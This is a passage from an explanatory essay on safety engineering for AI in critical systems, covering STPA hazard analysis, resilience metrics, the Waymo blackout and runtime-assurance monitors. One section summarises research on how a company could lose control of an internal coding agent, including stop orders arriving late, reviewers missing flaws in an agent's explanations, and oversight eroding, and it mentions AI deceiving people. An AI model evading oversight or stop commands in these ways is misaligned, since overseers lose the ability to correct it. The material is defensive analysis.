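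Uber's decisions had made her attention more important. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn. It had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Arizona did little to oversee the testing.

In STAMP's terms, the software braked too late because its process model was wrong. Uber's engineers also had a wrong model of the operator. They assumed the operator was watching the road, and the company made little use of the recordings that could have corrected this assumption. The delay, the disabled brakes and the smaller crew each had a reason, but together they left one person as the only protection against the software's mistakes.

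At least one part of the system did fail in this crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. A more attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg's life. But dismissing this operator would not have removed the delay, and people who supervise automation for hours often stop paying attention.

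An ordinary FMEA should have included a row for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and that might have been enough. However, a table with one row per failure would have been less likely than an analysis of control and interaction to show that Uber was removing several safeguards at once.

Car safety engineers already accept part of Leveson's argument. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach called safety of the intended functionality, which covers hazards from inadequate functions and gaps in specifications as well as from broken components.

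### Applying STPA to the grid adviser

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson based on STAMP, has four steps.

First, the team lists the losses that the people responsible for the system will not accept. For the grid adviser, these might be blackouts, damaged equipment and money wasted on unnecessary reserve. The team then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the grid holds too little reserve to cope if a major power source stops. This state is hazardous even on days when no power source stops.

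Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint that the reserve must always cover the loss of a major source. A second constraint applies if the reserve falls short, for instance that the control room must detect the shortage and correct it within 30 minutes.

Second, the team draws the control structure. The controller orders reserve from power stations and sees their output. The adviser receives data on weather, demand and generation and sends the controller a recommendation. Managers set the reserve policy, and the supplier issues new versions of the model. The team checks that each controller gets the feedback it needs. If nobody tells the supplier when controllers reject a recommendation, the drawing will show that this feedback is missing.

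Third, the team takes each control action and works out how it could be unsafe in four ways. For the controller's order for reserve, the results might be:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller orders no extra reserve as a storm approaches |
| Given wrongly | The controller orders reserve from a power station whose line is already full |
| Wrong timing or order | The controller orders reserve after it is too late to start the slower power stations |
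| Wrong duration | The controller releases the reserve while demand is still high |

Fourth, the team looks for causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may misjudge correct information, or the information may be wrong or late. A safe order can also fail because it never reaches the power station or the power station does not respond.

A part-by-part FMEA would probably miss the following scenario. Suppose the country imports 1,000 megawatts through an undersea cable. Before the operator bought the adviser, controllers started with a reserve figure that covered forecast errors and domestic power stations, then added an allowance for losing the cable. The adviser calculates only the first figure, as documented in its manual. But its screen labels the number "reserve requirement", and a new controller assumes that it includes the allowance for the cable.

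One evening, the adviser recommends 1,200 megawatts of reserve and the controller orders exactly that. The forecast is good, because domestic problems use 1,100 megawatts. Then the cable fails, and the grid needs 2,100 megawatts, 900 more than it has.

In an FMEA, the team would find that the forecast is accurate, the screen shows the right number and the controller follows the recommendation. They would record that reserve covers the loss of the cable. In an STPA, the team starts from the unsafe action, ordering too little reserve while the cable is importing power, and asks why that order might seem right to the controller. The obvious answer is that the controller believes the number includes the cable, so the team checks how the number is labelled. The screen could list what the number excludes or, better, show a total that includes the cable.

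A thoughtful FMEA team could also find this problem, especially with the broader version of FMEA that Pan and colleagues propose. STPA's advantage is that analysts examine the controller's beliefs as a routine step.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how an AI company might lose control of a coding agent it uses internally. The researchers modelled a generic company from public documents, with three controllers: an engineer, a safety and security team, and the agent itself. They identified six losses, eight hazards and seven control actions, and from these derived 22 unsafe control actions, none of which involved an action lasting too long or stopping too soon. They then used a language model to help generate about 250 causal scenarios. These scenarios were too detailed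 to be useful, so the researchers used a second copy of the model to group them into about 30 general ones, although the published table has 35.

In one of their examples, the agent has already produced something harmful by the time the security team orders it to stop. The team may have seen the problem in time but had to wait for approval, or the alert may have sat in a queue. Neither explanation requires a broken component, and testing the model alone would not reveal either.

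The study also compares STPA with two related methods. The first, system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), checks whether a planned system has complete lines of control. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to published safety frameworks and found an executive who could authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no named person who could restrict its use later. The second, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create a hazard. A FRAM analysis showed that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may check only that the two agree.

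The three methods found different kinds of problem, which is a reason to combine them. But Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA for its focus on components and did not try it on the same system, so their study cannot show how many of these problems it would have missed.

Other comparisons have similar limits. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an AI research agent and identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that an existing safety argument had not made explicit. That argument was only a sketch, and Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that STPA found hazards other methods had missed, but that evidence comes from systems without AI.

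*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines a two-armed robot that holds a patient in position for a breast X-ray. Many people with limited upper-body strength cannot hold the position themselves, and staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. The researchers mapped the procedure with clinicians and patient representatives, then used STPA alongside a method that checks information flows for messages that are missing, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards came from badly timed actions and people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, so the researchers wrote requirements that make safety depend less on perfect human timing. The robot is still a prototype, so it is too early to know whether these are the hazards that matter most in a clinic.

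The same reasoning applies to office software. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can read events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague the reason. Each tool works correctly, but the combination reveals private medical information. Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to derive a rule against such emails that a separate program could enforce. In a mathematical model of the agent, private data could leak without the rule, but they found no leak once it was added, at least in the sequences of limited length that they checked.

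None of these studies followed a deployed system to see whether STPA reduced its accidents. The closest they come to a practical result is a pilot at Google, described by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. According to the published account, fixing those defects earlier would "likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight.

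### How far to trust an STPA

STPA can produce an overwhelming amount of material. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that analysts consider four types of failure for each control action, then four types of scenario for each unsafe control action. Seven control actions therefore give up to 112 combinations, each of which may contain several scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls the method labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and says engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake.

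Language models can speed up the analysis, but they need supervision. *SAMD* (2026), which presents an STPA tool for medical devices, cites a study that used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. That study stressed that experts need to intervene. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats an AI-assisted analysis tool as a system with hazards of its own, such as sending out a report with unresolved errors.

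A long list of scenarios is also hard to act on without probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank theirs because they lack data on how often such events occur. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best guide where nothing similar has happened before. That argument is reasonable for loss of control of advanced AI, but weaker for the grid adviser, whose operator has years of records. If the cable fails twice a year while importing power, and controllers forget the allowance one time in ten, the two will coincide about once every five years. STPA is good at finding such scenarios, and the operator can then use reliability data to judge how urgent each one is compared with other risks, provided that it measures how often controllers forget.

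The results also depend on who does the analysis, a weakness that FMEA shares. One team might treat the adviser as a controller, because staff nearly always follow it, and look for unsafe recommendations. Another might treat it as a source of information and look for misleading feedback. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would identify different hazards, and say that the method makes such judgements open to inspection.

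A team also cannot tell when its list of scenarios is complete. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis technique that guarantees a complete list. Two teams working separately can provide a partial check. If one finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 between them, so about 30 are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy scenarios, particularly if they use the same language model.

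A more fundamental difficulty is that analysts can inspect the rules in a conventional program but cannot fully determine what a neural network assumes about the grid (its process model). Barrett and colleagues reply that people are "somewhat inscrutable black boxes" too, and that STPA already handles systems run by people. This is only partly convincing, because engineers have long experience of how human controllers misunderstand things and can question them afterwards. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it could deceive.

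Analysts can still learn something without looking inside the model. For example, the grid adviser receives no data about the undersea cable, so it cannot account for a fault there. Analysts can also extend the control structure to include the people who choose the training data and approve new versions. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) mentions an extension called DeepSTPA, which covers failures across a model's life cycle. But if the adviser misjudges foggy mornings for reasons nobody can identify, STPA will only show where to put a safeguard.

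Finally, the control structure changes after the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company could grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alerts that never seem to find a problem, and give the same reviewers more code to check. Each change may be sensible but still weakens control. A new model can also suddenly make the existing safeguards unsuitable. They recommend tracking figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions.

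## The case for building the capacity to adapt and recover

No team can list every way a system might fail, so resilience engineers study how far a service deteriorates when something goes wrong, who notices, and how people restore it. A grid operator may never learn on which mornings its AI adviser will recommend the wrong reserve, but it can make sure that controllers would spot the error and could set the reserve without the adviser.

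In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine into accidents that nobody foresaw, which he called "normal accidents". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the theory to AI and argues that firms and countries prepared for recurring accidents could overtake those that develop the technology first. He supports this with four scenarios, which show how preparation could help but not that it has.

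*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains why AI may cope badly with unforeseen accidents. Training prepares a system for the kinds of variation in its data, but a crisis can spread from the electricity network to telecommunications and beyond in ways the data never included. In conditions its training didn't cover, a system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

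Engineers use "resilience" for two things. In infrastructure engineering, it often means a measured curve of performance before, during and after a disturbance. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Richard Cook use it for the capacity of people and organisations to cope with surprise. A company can have an excellent curve for years without this capacity because nothing has tested it.

*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) draws a definition of resilience from American government standards that covers some of both adaptation and recovery. A resilient system's operators prepare for disruption, keep its essential functions going even in a degraded state, and restore full service within the time its purpose requires. The last condition is useful because it makes the operator choose a deadline. The grid adviser could be down for a day if controllers have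 a good substitute, but a shortage of reserve may need correcting within 30 minutes.

### Measuring resilience with a performance curve

Bilal Ayyub, a civil engineer who co-wrote the framework with Mishra and colleagues, developed the performance curve for physical infrastructure. The curve stays level until an incident, falls during the failure and climbs during the recovery. For an AI system, its height represents how well the system does its job, including its accuracy.

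The framework distinguishes failures by how performance falls. Performance collapses suddenly in a brittle failure, as when the grid adviser crashes, and declines gradually in a ductile failure, as when the adviser's forecasts drift. In a graceful failure, the system gives up some performance in a controlled way and keeps working. For example, if the adviser lost its solar data, it could recommend a larger reserve and give the controller the reason.

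Mishra and colleagues use Ayyub's formula to turn the curve into a single score:

Re = (Ti + F·ΔTf + R·ΔTr) / (Ti + ΔTf + ΔTr).

Ti is the time before the incident, ΔTf is the duration of the failure and ΔTr is the duration of the recovery. F is the average performance during the failure and R is the average performance during the recovery, both as shares of normal performance. On a graph of performance over time, each is the area under the actual curve divided by the area under the normal curve.

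Suppose a system works normally for 90 days, runs at 50% of normal performance for one day, and then at 80% for two days while engineers repair it:

Re = (90 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) / (90 + 1 + 2) = 92.1 / 93, or about 0.990.

A second system works normally for 365 days and then stops completely for three days. Its score is 365 / 368, or about 0.992. The three-day blackout therefore scores slightly better than a partial loss of service, only because it came after a longer quiet period. The score is an average over time, so it hides rare, severe events.

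Reporting the lost service separately is more informative. The first system lost 0.5 days' worth of service during the failure and 0.4 during the recovery, for a total of 0.9. The second lost three days' worth. These figures don't depend on the length of the quiet period, and an operator can consider them alongside the lowest level of performance and the time to full recovery.

Mishra and colleagues also propose an AI Resilience Index:

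AI Resilience Index = recovery rate / frequency of failures.

They define the recovery rate as how quickly a system returns to normal. If a repair takes MTTR on average, the natural recovery rate is 1 / MTTR, and the frequency of failures is 1 / MTBF. The index is then

(1 / MTTR) / (1 / MTBF) = MTBF / MTTR.

Availability equals the index divided by one plus the index, so the pump with an availability of 100 / 101 has an index of 100. Anyone who knows one number can calculate the other, so the index adds no information beyond availability. The index also can't be calculated for ChatGPT in the framework's own case study, which lists a mean time to recovery of 0 days, because that would require dividing by zero.

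Deciding what counts as performance is a harder problem for any such score. If the grid adviser fails and controllers switch to a generous fixed reserve, the grid is as secure as before but costs more to run. The security curve would stay flat while the cost savings curve dropped sharply. An operator needs both, because a manager who sees only the savings may press staff to bring the adviser back too soon.

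### Adapting to surprises

Woods uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's ability to stretch when events push it beyond its design limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. Every team has limited people, hours and spare machines, and is in danger when it has committed nearly all of them. A team with graceful extensibility notices that it is running short and finds more capacity before it runs out.

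During a storm, a grid controller may be keeping up with the alarms but taking a little longer to handle each one than the last. A good controller calls in a colleague, postpones planned maintenance and warns the neighbouring grid while there is still time. The performance curve might then stay flat all night. It would also stay flat if the storm happened to weaken just before an unprepared controller lost track, so a flat curve does not show whether the controller was prepared.

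Hollnagel distinguishes work as managers plan it from work as staff do it. The grid operator's manual might require controllers to check all 48 of the adviser's daily recommendations against the forecast. On a busy day, they check the morning and evening peaks and glance at the rest. One experienced controller also adds 100 megawatts on foggy mornings, because she has learned that the adviser's recommendations are wrong then.

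Managers who know only the manual will see a good safety record and may decide that the adviser can run by itself, which would remove a correction they did not know existed. This is a strong practical reason to watch how people work before automating any of their work. Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method, which Carlucci and colleagues tried on a coding agent, has the same purpose.

Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, went further in his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail*, arguing that complex systems always contain several faults at once and keep running because people continually work around them. Investigators who ask only what the controller did wrong on the day of a blackout therefore miss what she did right on similar days. But controllers who quietly correct bad recommendations also keep them out of the failure log, so the supplier never hears about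 them.

This second meaning of resilience is hard to measure. An operator can get some evidence by withdrawing the adviser for an afternoon without warning and timing how long controllers take to notice and set a safe reserve, though such a drill only tests a surprise that somebody planned. Sharma and Pursiainen also caution against assuming that people will improvise well. Stress narrows their attention and makes misjudgements more likely, so neither human nor machine judgement is enough alone in a crisis.

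### Fallbacks, rollback and manual operation

In practice, resilience starts with a fallback mode, a simpler way of doing the job when the normal one fails. For the grid adviser, this could be a table of fixed reserve levels. The table needs a clear trigger, such as a weather file more than six hours old or three large forecast errors in a day, and someone on duty with the authority to use it. It also needs upkeep, because if a new undersea cable brings in 1,000 megawatts and nobody updates the levels, the fallback will leave the grid short of reserve.

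Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the software, works well when a new release caused the trouble. It works less well against drift, because the older model learned from even older data. The older version may also be unable to read data files whose format has since changed. Engineers can guard against this by running the previous version alongside the current one and checking its output. Rollback restores only the software, so it does not cancel an email that an AI agent has sent or a contract for reserve that it has signed.

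Manual operation depends on having enough people. If the AI agents at California's grid organisation failed, five analysts working eight-hour shifts could take over the 40 hours of daily outage reviews. Two analysts could review only 40% of the requests, and managers would need to have decided beforehand which to review first. Some tasks cannot be done manually. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing electrical loads within milliseconds.

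Stopping an AI system can also be difficult because tasks it has already started may continue. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* addresses this problem. Suppose the grid operator lets an AI agent buy reserve, and a controller presses stop at 2:00. The agent makes no new decisions, but an order it placed in another program's queue still goes out at 2:30. To stop the agent properly, the software would have to cancel queued orders, withdraw the agent's passwords and show the controller which purchases had already gone through. The controller would then need another source of reserve, because cancelling the orders could leave the grid short.

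Staff also need to know who has authority at each stage of a disturbance. Sharma and Pursiainen match four levels of human oversight to different tasks. Software acts alone, within limits set in advance, where people would be too slow. People supervise it during steady operation and can step in. They approve each major action when restoring service, and in a crisis they set the software's goals and limits. An operator may switch between these levels or use several at once. The scheme is sensible, but Sharma and Pursiainen base it on earlier literature and have not tested it in a working control room. It also leaves a practical difficulty, because a disturbance can multiply the number of actions waiting for approval.

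### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service, and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars sent requests that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road and added to the congestion.

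Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. A larger power cut can generate requests faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, using invented figures, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises demand to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. Once demand returns to normal, staff need another hour to clear the queue. Any service that relies on people to resolve doubtful cases has a similar limit.

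Waymo's figure of 7,000 successful crossings is less reassuring beside the number of failures. In January, the company had not said how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco later reported 1,593 stoppages, based on data Waymo had submitted to the state's utilities commission. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is more than one stoppage for every five successful crossings, although a car could stall at a junction and later cross it.

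It is less clear how many separate cars were involved. Some accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but a count of stoppages could include the same car several times. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, gives the size of Waymo's Bay Area fleet only as more than 800 cars.

The effects reached beyond the taxis' passengers. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's emergency services line, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That line was the planned way to reach Waymo, but in practice the mayor texted the locations of stalled cars to the company's chief executive.

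Those messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), help show how long the company took to respond. At 4 p.m., Waymo's press office said that the cars were still serving the city. At 5:46, the mayor wrote that one was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6:00. At 8:24, its chief executive first confirmed in the messages that the reported locations were clear, saying that her staff had cleared them before 7:00 and apologising that nobody had told the mayor.

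Waymo had several ways to reduce the load on its remote staff before then. It could have paused new trips when the queue began to grow, or told cars to pull over if nobody answered within a minute. It eventually directed the fleet to park and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Stopping the cars immediately would have been worse, since a car that halts in a junction blocks traffic.

Faster answers might not have been enough either. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so staff would have had to move them in the right order. That is difficult if each remote employee sees only one car's problem at a time.

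The case also shows the weakness of a performance curve. Service resumed a day later, so a curve based on completed rides would show one bad day, and the resilience formula would give an otherwise quiet year a score of about 0.997. The curve would omit the ambulance and show the pause in service as the worst moment of the day, even though pausing was the decision that helped the city.

San Francisco is a fair example of what resilience engineers call brittleness. The cars and the remote staff coped with ordinary faults but fell behind when many cars needed help at once. But this was foreseeable in a city that prepares for earthquakes, and a simple calculation of how many requests staff could answer during a large power cut might have revealed the problem years earlier. The case supports planning for known hazards at least as much as preparing for unknown ones.

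Waymo promised to improve its emergency plans, expand its training for emergency services and give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The extra information should reduce requests in the next power cut, though it may do little in a flood. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations. California's motor vehicle department said it was drafting standards for the responsiveness of remote drivers. San Francisco cannot regulate the cars itself.

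Dozens of Waymo cars later got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). In November, several stalled in floodwater (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). The same month, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways over a separate problem with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

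These incidents suggest that fixing the problems exposed by one kind of disturbance did not prepare the fleet for the next. They do not show that Waymo is getting less resilient, because its fleet has grown and journalists rarely report the storms that its cars drive through without trouble. Regulators could find out whether it is by collecting the same figures for every major disturbance, including stoppages per car on the road, the wait for remote help and the time taken to clear the streets.

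### Fourteen hours at Amazon Web Services

Cloud services can develop backlogs too. Amazon Web Services rents computing power to much of the internet, including AI companies. The company reported that at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in its automation removed the internet addresses of a widely used database service in northern Virginia. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

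That did not end the outage, because the software that starts new virtual servers depended on the same database and by then had more unfinished work than it could get through. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began limiting new work and restarting parts of the software, but customers could not start new servers normally until 1:50 p.m. It took less than three hours to repair the original fault and more than eleven to recover from its effects.

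A conventional program caused this outage, but the recovery would have been much the same with a learned component. The lesson for AI services is that restarting a failed part and restoring a service are separate jobs, and each needs rehearsal. The initial fault can also be ordinary. The transportation secretary blamed an improperly configured router for a nationwide halt to American flights in late 2026, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

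### Paying for resilience before it is needed

In their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies should fund spare staff, spare equipment and drills now, even though these cost money every year and may not prove useful for a decade. They compare AI with the internet in the 1990s, when American utilities began connecting their systems to it and took on security problems they still struggle with. Once an operator has built its work around AI, going back or adding safeguards may be too expensive.

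The paper recommends that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental organisations follow established practices for introducing risky technology when they bring AI into critical infrastructure. It argues that this is a good time to add the cost of resilience because so much money is going into AI. The timing argument is convincing for staffing and contracts, which are hard to change later. It is less clear for technical safeguards, because an operator that buys them today may have to replace them when its supplier changes the model.

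RAND (2026), an American research organisation, goes further and proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy. That goal may be too broad to help an operator choose between a second weather supplier and another controller. The choice depends on how often each would be needed and how much harm it would prevent, so the operator still needs failure rates and hazard analysis.

RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) makes a more specific proposal. Governments would pay for training places, encourage experienced workers to stay, document procedures, and keep a pool of people who regularly requalify and take part in drills. The paper argues that markets are good at cutting costs but often poor at keeping capacity for emergencies. A power company that employs idle controllers pays the whole cost of a benefit shared by everyone on the grid.

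### Where recovery is too late or impossible

Recovery helps only if the damage is still repairable. Waymo could return its cars to the road the next day, but the ambulance had already lost 40 minutes. A hospital can replace a radiology model that misses tumours, but some of its patients will have lost the chance of early treatment. Operators have to prevent this kind of harm, and a record of quick repairs is not evidence that they can.

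People also cannot recover from a failure they have not noticed. If the earlier system with 90 quiet days and a score of 0.990 had really been running at 80% for 30 of those days because of an undetected error, its true score would be (60 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.5 + 1.6) / 93, or about 0.926, but the operator's records would still show 0.990. Unnoticed wrong answers count as quiet time, so the measure overstates performance most where monitoring is weakest. An outage is much easier to recover from, because customers complain within minutes.

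Finally, a manual fallback may be documented even though nobody can still carry it out. RAND gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many American government systems still use but few programmers learn. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments going, and were lucky that some were still available. Written instructions may not replace such people, because much of what they know comes from doing the job, and even staff who remain can lose skills they no longer practise. A grid operator that has relied on its adviser for ten years should therefore check that someone on tonight's shift can still set the reserve without it.

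## The case for bounding learned components with simpler, verifiable parts

Certification engineers, who judge whether a design is safe enough to approve, want to rule out failures that cause damage before anyone can recover from them. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and nobody knows how to show that a large neural network meets that standard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as out of reach.

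Many of these engineers therefore refuse to rest a critical safety claim on a learned component. They limit what the component can do and rest the claim on a simpler part that they can verify, meaning they can show it meets its written requirements. For example, a grid operator can set a minimum reserve and enforce it with a few lines of conventional code, even though nobody can specify in advance the right amount of reserve for every half hour of next year.

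### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance checks a system's actions while it runs and replaces unsafe ones. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment. Simplex combines a high-performance but not fully verified controller with a monitor and a simple backup controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the standard design, in which engineers certify the monitor and the backup beforehand.

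If the high-performance controller is a learned component, each cycle runs as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

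Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the mathematics. Let x be the current state, u the proposed action and F(x, u) the predicted next state. S is a set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The rule is then

action taken = u if F(x, u) is in S, and the backup's action otherwise.

Either way, the system ends up inside S. A system that starts in S therefore stays there whatever the learned controller proposes, provided that F predicts the next state accurately.

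S excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car driving towards a wall can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad, where v is its speed, a is its braking rate and d is the distance to the wall. At 40 metres, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is about 25 metres per second, or 91 kilometres an hour. A car doing 110 kilometres an hour at that point is outside S because it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the backup still has time to work.

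Engineers can calculate S in advance for a simple system. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the backup's actions a short time ahead on every cycle, although the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use such checks so that even the backup can be a neural network. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed.

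The US Air Force has had runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, in the form of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot. Auto GCAS did not need to predict how pilots behave, because it compares the aircraft's path with the terrain.

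The same independence is the main reason to use this approach with learned components. Engineers don't have to repeat the proof when a supplier replaces the model, so this part of the evidence stays valid even if the model changes every few months.

### A minimum reserve for the grid adviser

Suppose the grid operator puts a short program between the adviser and the controller's screen. It calculates

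reserve = max(adviser's figure, 600 MW) + output of the largest single source.

On the evening the undersea cable failed, the program would have added the cable's 1,000 megawatts to the adviser's 1,200 and shown the controller 2,200, enough to cover the 2,100 the grid needed. An error by the adviser could not have removed the allowance for the cable.

Engineers can test this program thoroughly because it has only two inputs. It should read the output of power sources directly from their meters, so that a fault in the adviser's data cannot also affect the program. If a reading is missing or old, the program can assume the cable is running at full capacity. Hobbs and colleagues recommend similar checks for missing signals and implausible values. The check also happens a day ahead, while the operator can still start the slower power stations.

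However, the program only enforces a minimum and cannot determine the correct figure. If the adviser recommends 300 megawatts on a foggy morning that needs 1,100, the program raises the figure to 600, which leaves the grid 500 megawatts short. A floor of 1,100 would have prevented that shortfall, but it would also have blocked every sound recommendation below 1,100, and those recommendations save the most money. The operator still depends on the learned component whenever the requirement is above the floor.

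### How much risk gets past the monitor

If a learned component makes dangerous errors at a rate λ, and the monitor catches a share c of them, then

remaining rate = λ × (1 − c).

A component that makes dangerous errors at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour makes one about every six weeks of continuous use. If a monitor catches 99% of them, the rate of uncaught errors falls to 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one every 11 years. To reach a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor has to catch 99.99%.

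This calculation assumes that the backup always works. If the backup fails in a fraction b of its uses, the remaining rate is λ × (1 − c + cb). Even with 99.99% coverage, a backup that fails once in 1,000 uses leaves a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the target.

Engineers therefore have to justify the monitor's coverage rather than the learned component itself. That coverage depends on how many dangerous errors break the rule they chose to check, so better code will not necessarily raise it. The reserve program, for example, catches every recommendation below 600 megawatts but misses every higher recommendation that is still too low.

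Coverage also limits how far engineers can ignore changes in the model. If an updated model makes ten times as many dangerous errors and the monitor still catches 99% of them, ten times as many get through. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is meant to add confidence, and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

A monitor can also step in when it shouldn't. Suppose one in 1,000 of the adviser's 17,520 yearly recommendations is dangerous, and a stricter monitor than the one above rejects 1% of the sound ones. Each year it would catch at most 18 dangerous recommendations and reject about 175 sound ones, so at least 10 in 11 interventions would be unnecessary. An unnecessary rejection means the grid operator holds some extra reserve, but an unnecessary pull-up can wreck a fighter pilot's mission. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would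 probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make Auto GCAS wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to save the aircraft. An alert pilot would have acted by then. Uber's braking delay in Tempe was also meant to prevent false alarms.

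A false trip does more harm if the backup stays in control afterwards. In traditional Simplex the backup keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which presents a version that can return control to the neural network and retrain it. Returning control too early can make the system switch back and forth, which wears out machinery. A sensible compromise for the grid adviser would be to return control after several consecutive recommendations pass the check, and to require an engineer's approval after repeated trips.

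Runtime assurance adds parts that can fail or be attacked, so it is not always worth having. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller could do the whole job. A grid operator that would save little by using the adviser should keep its fixed table of reserves.

### Operating limits

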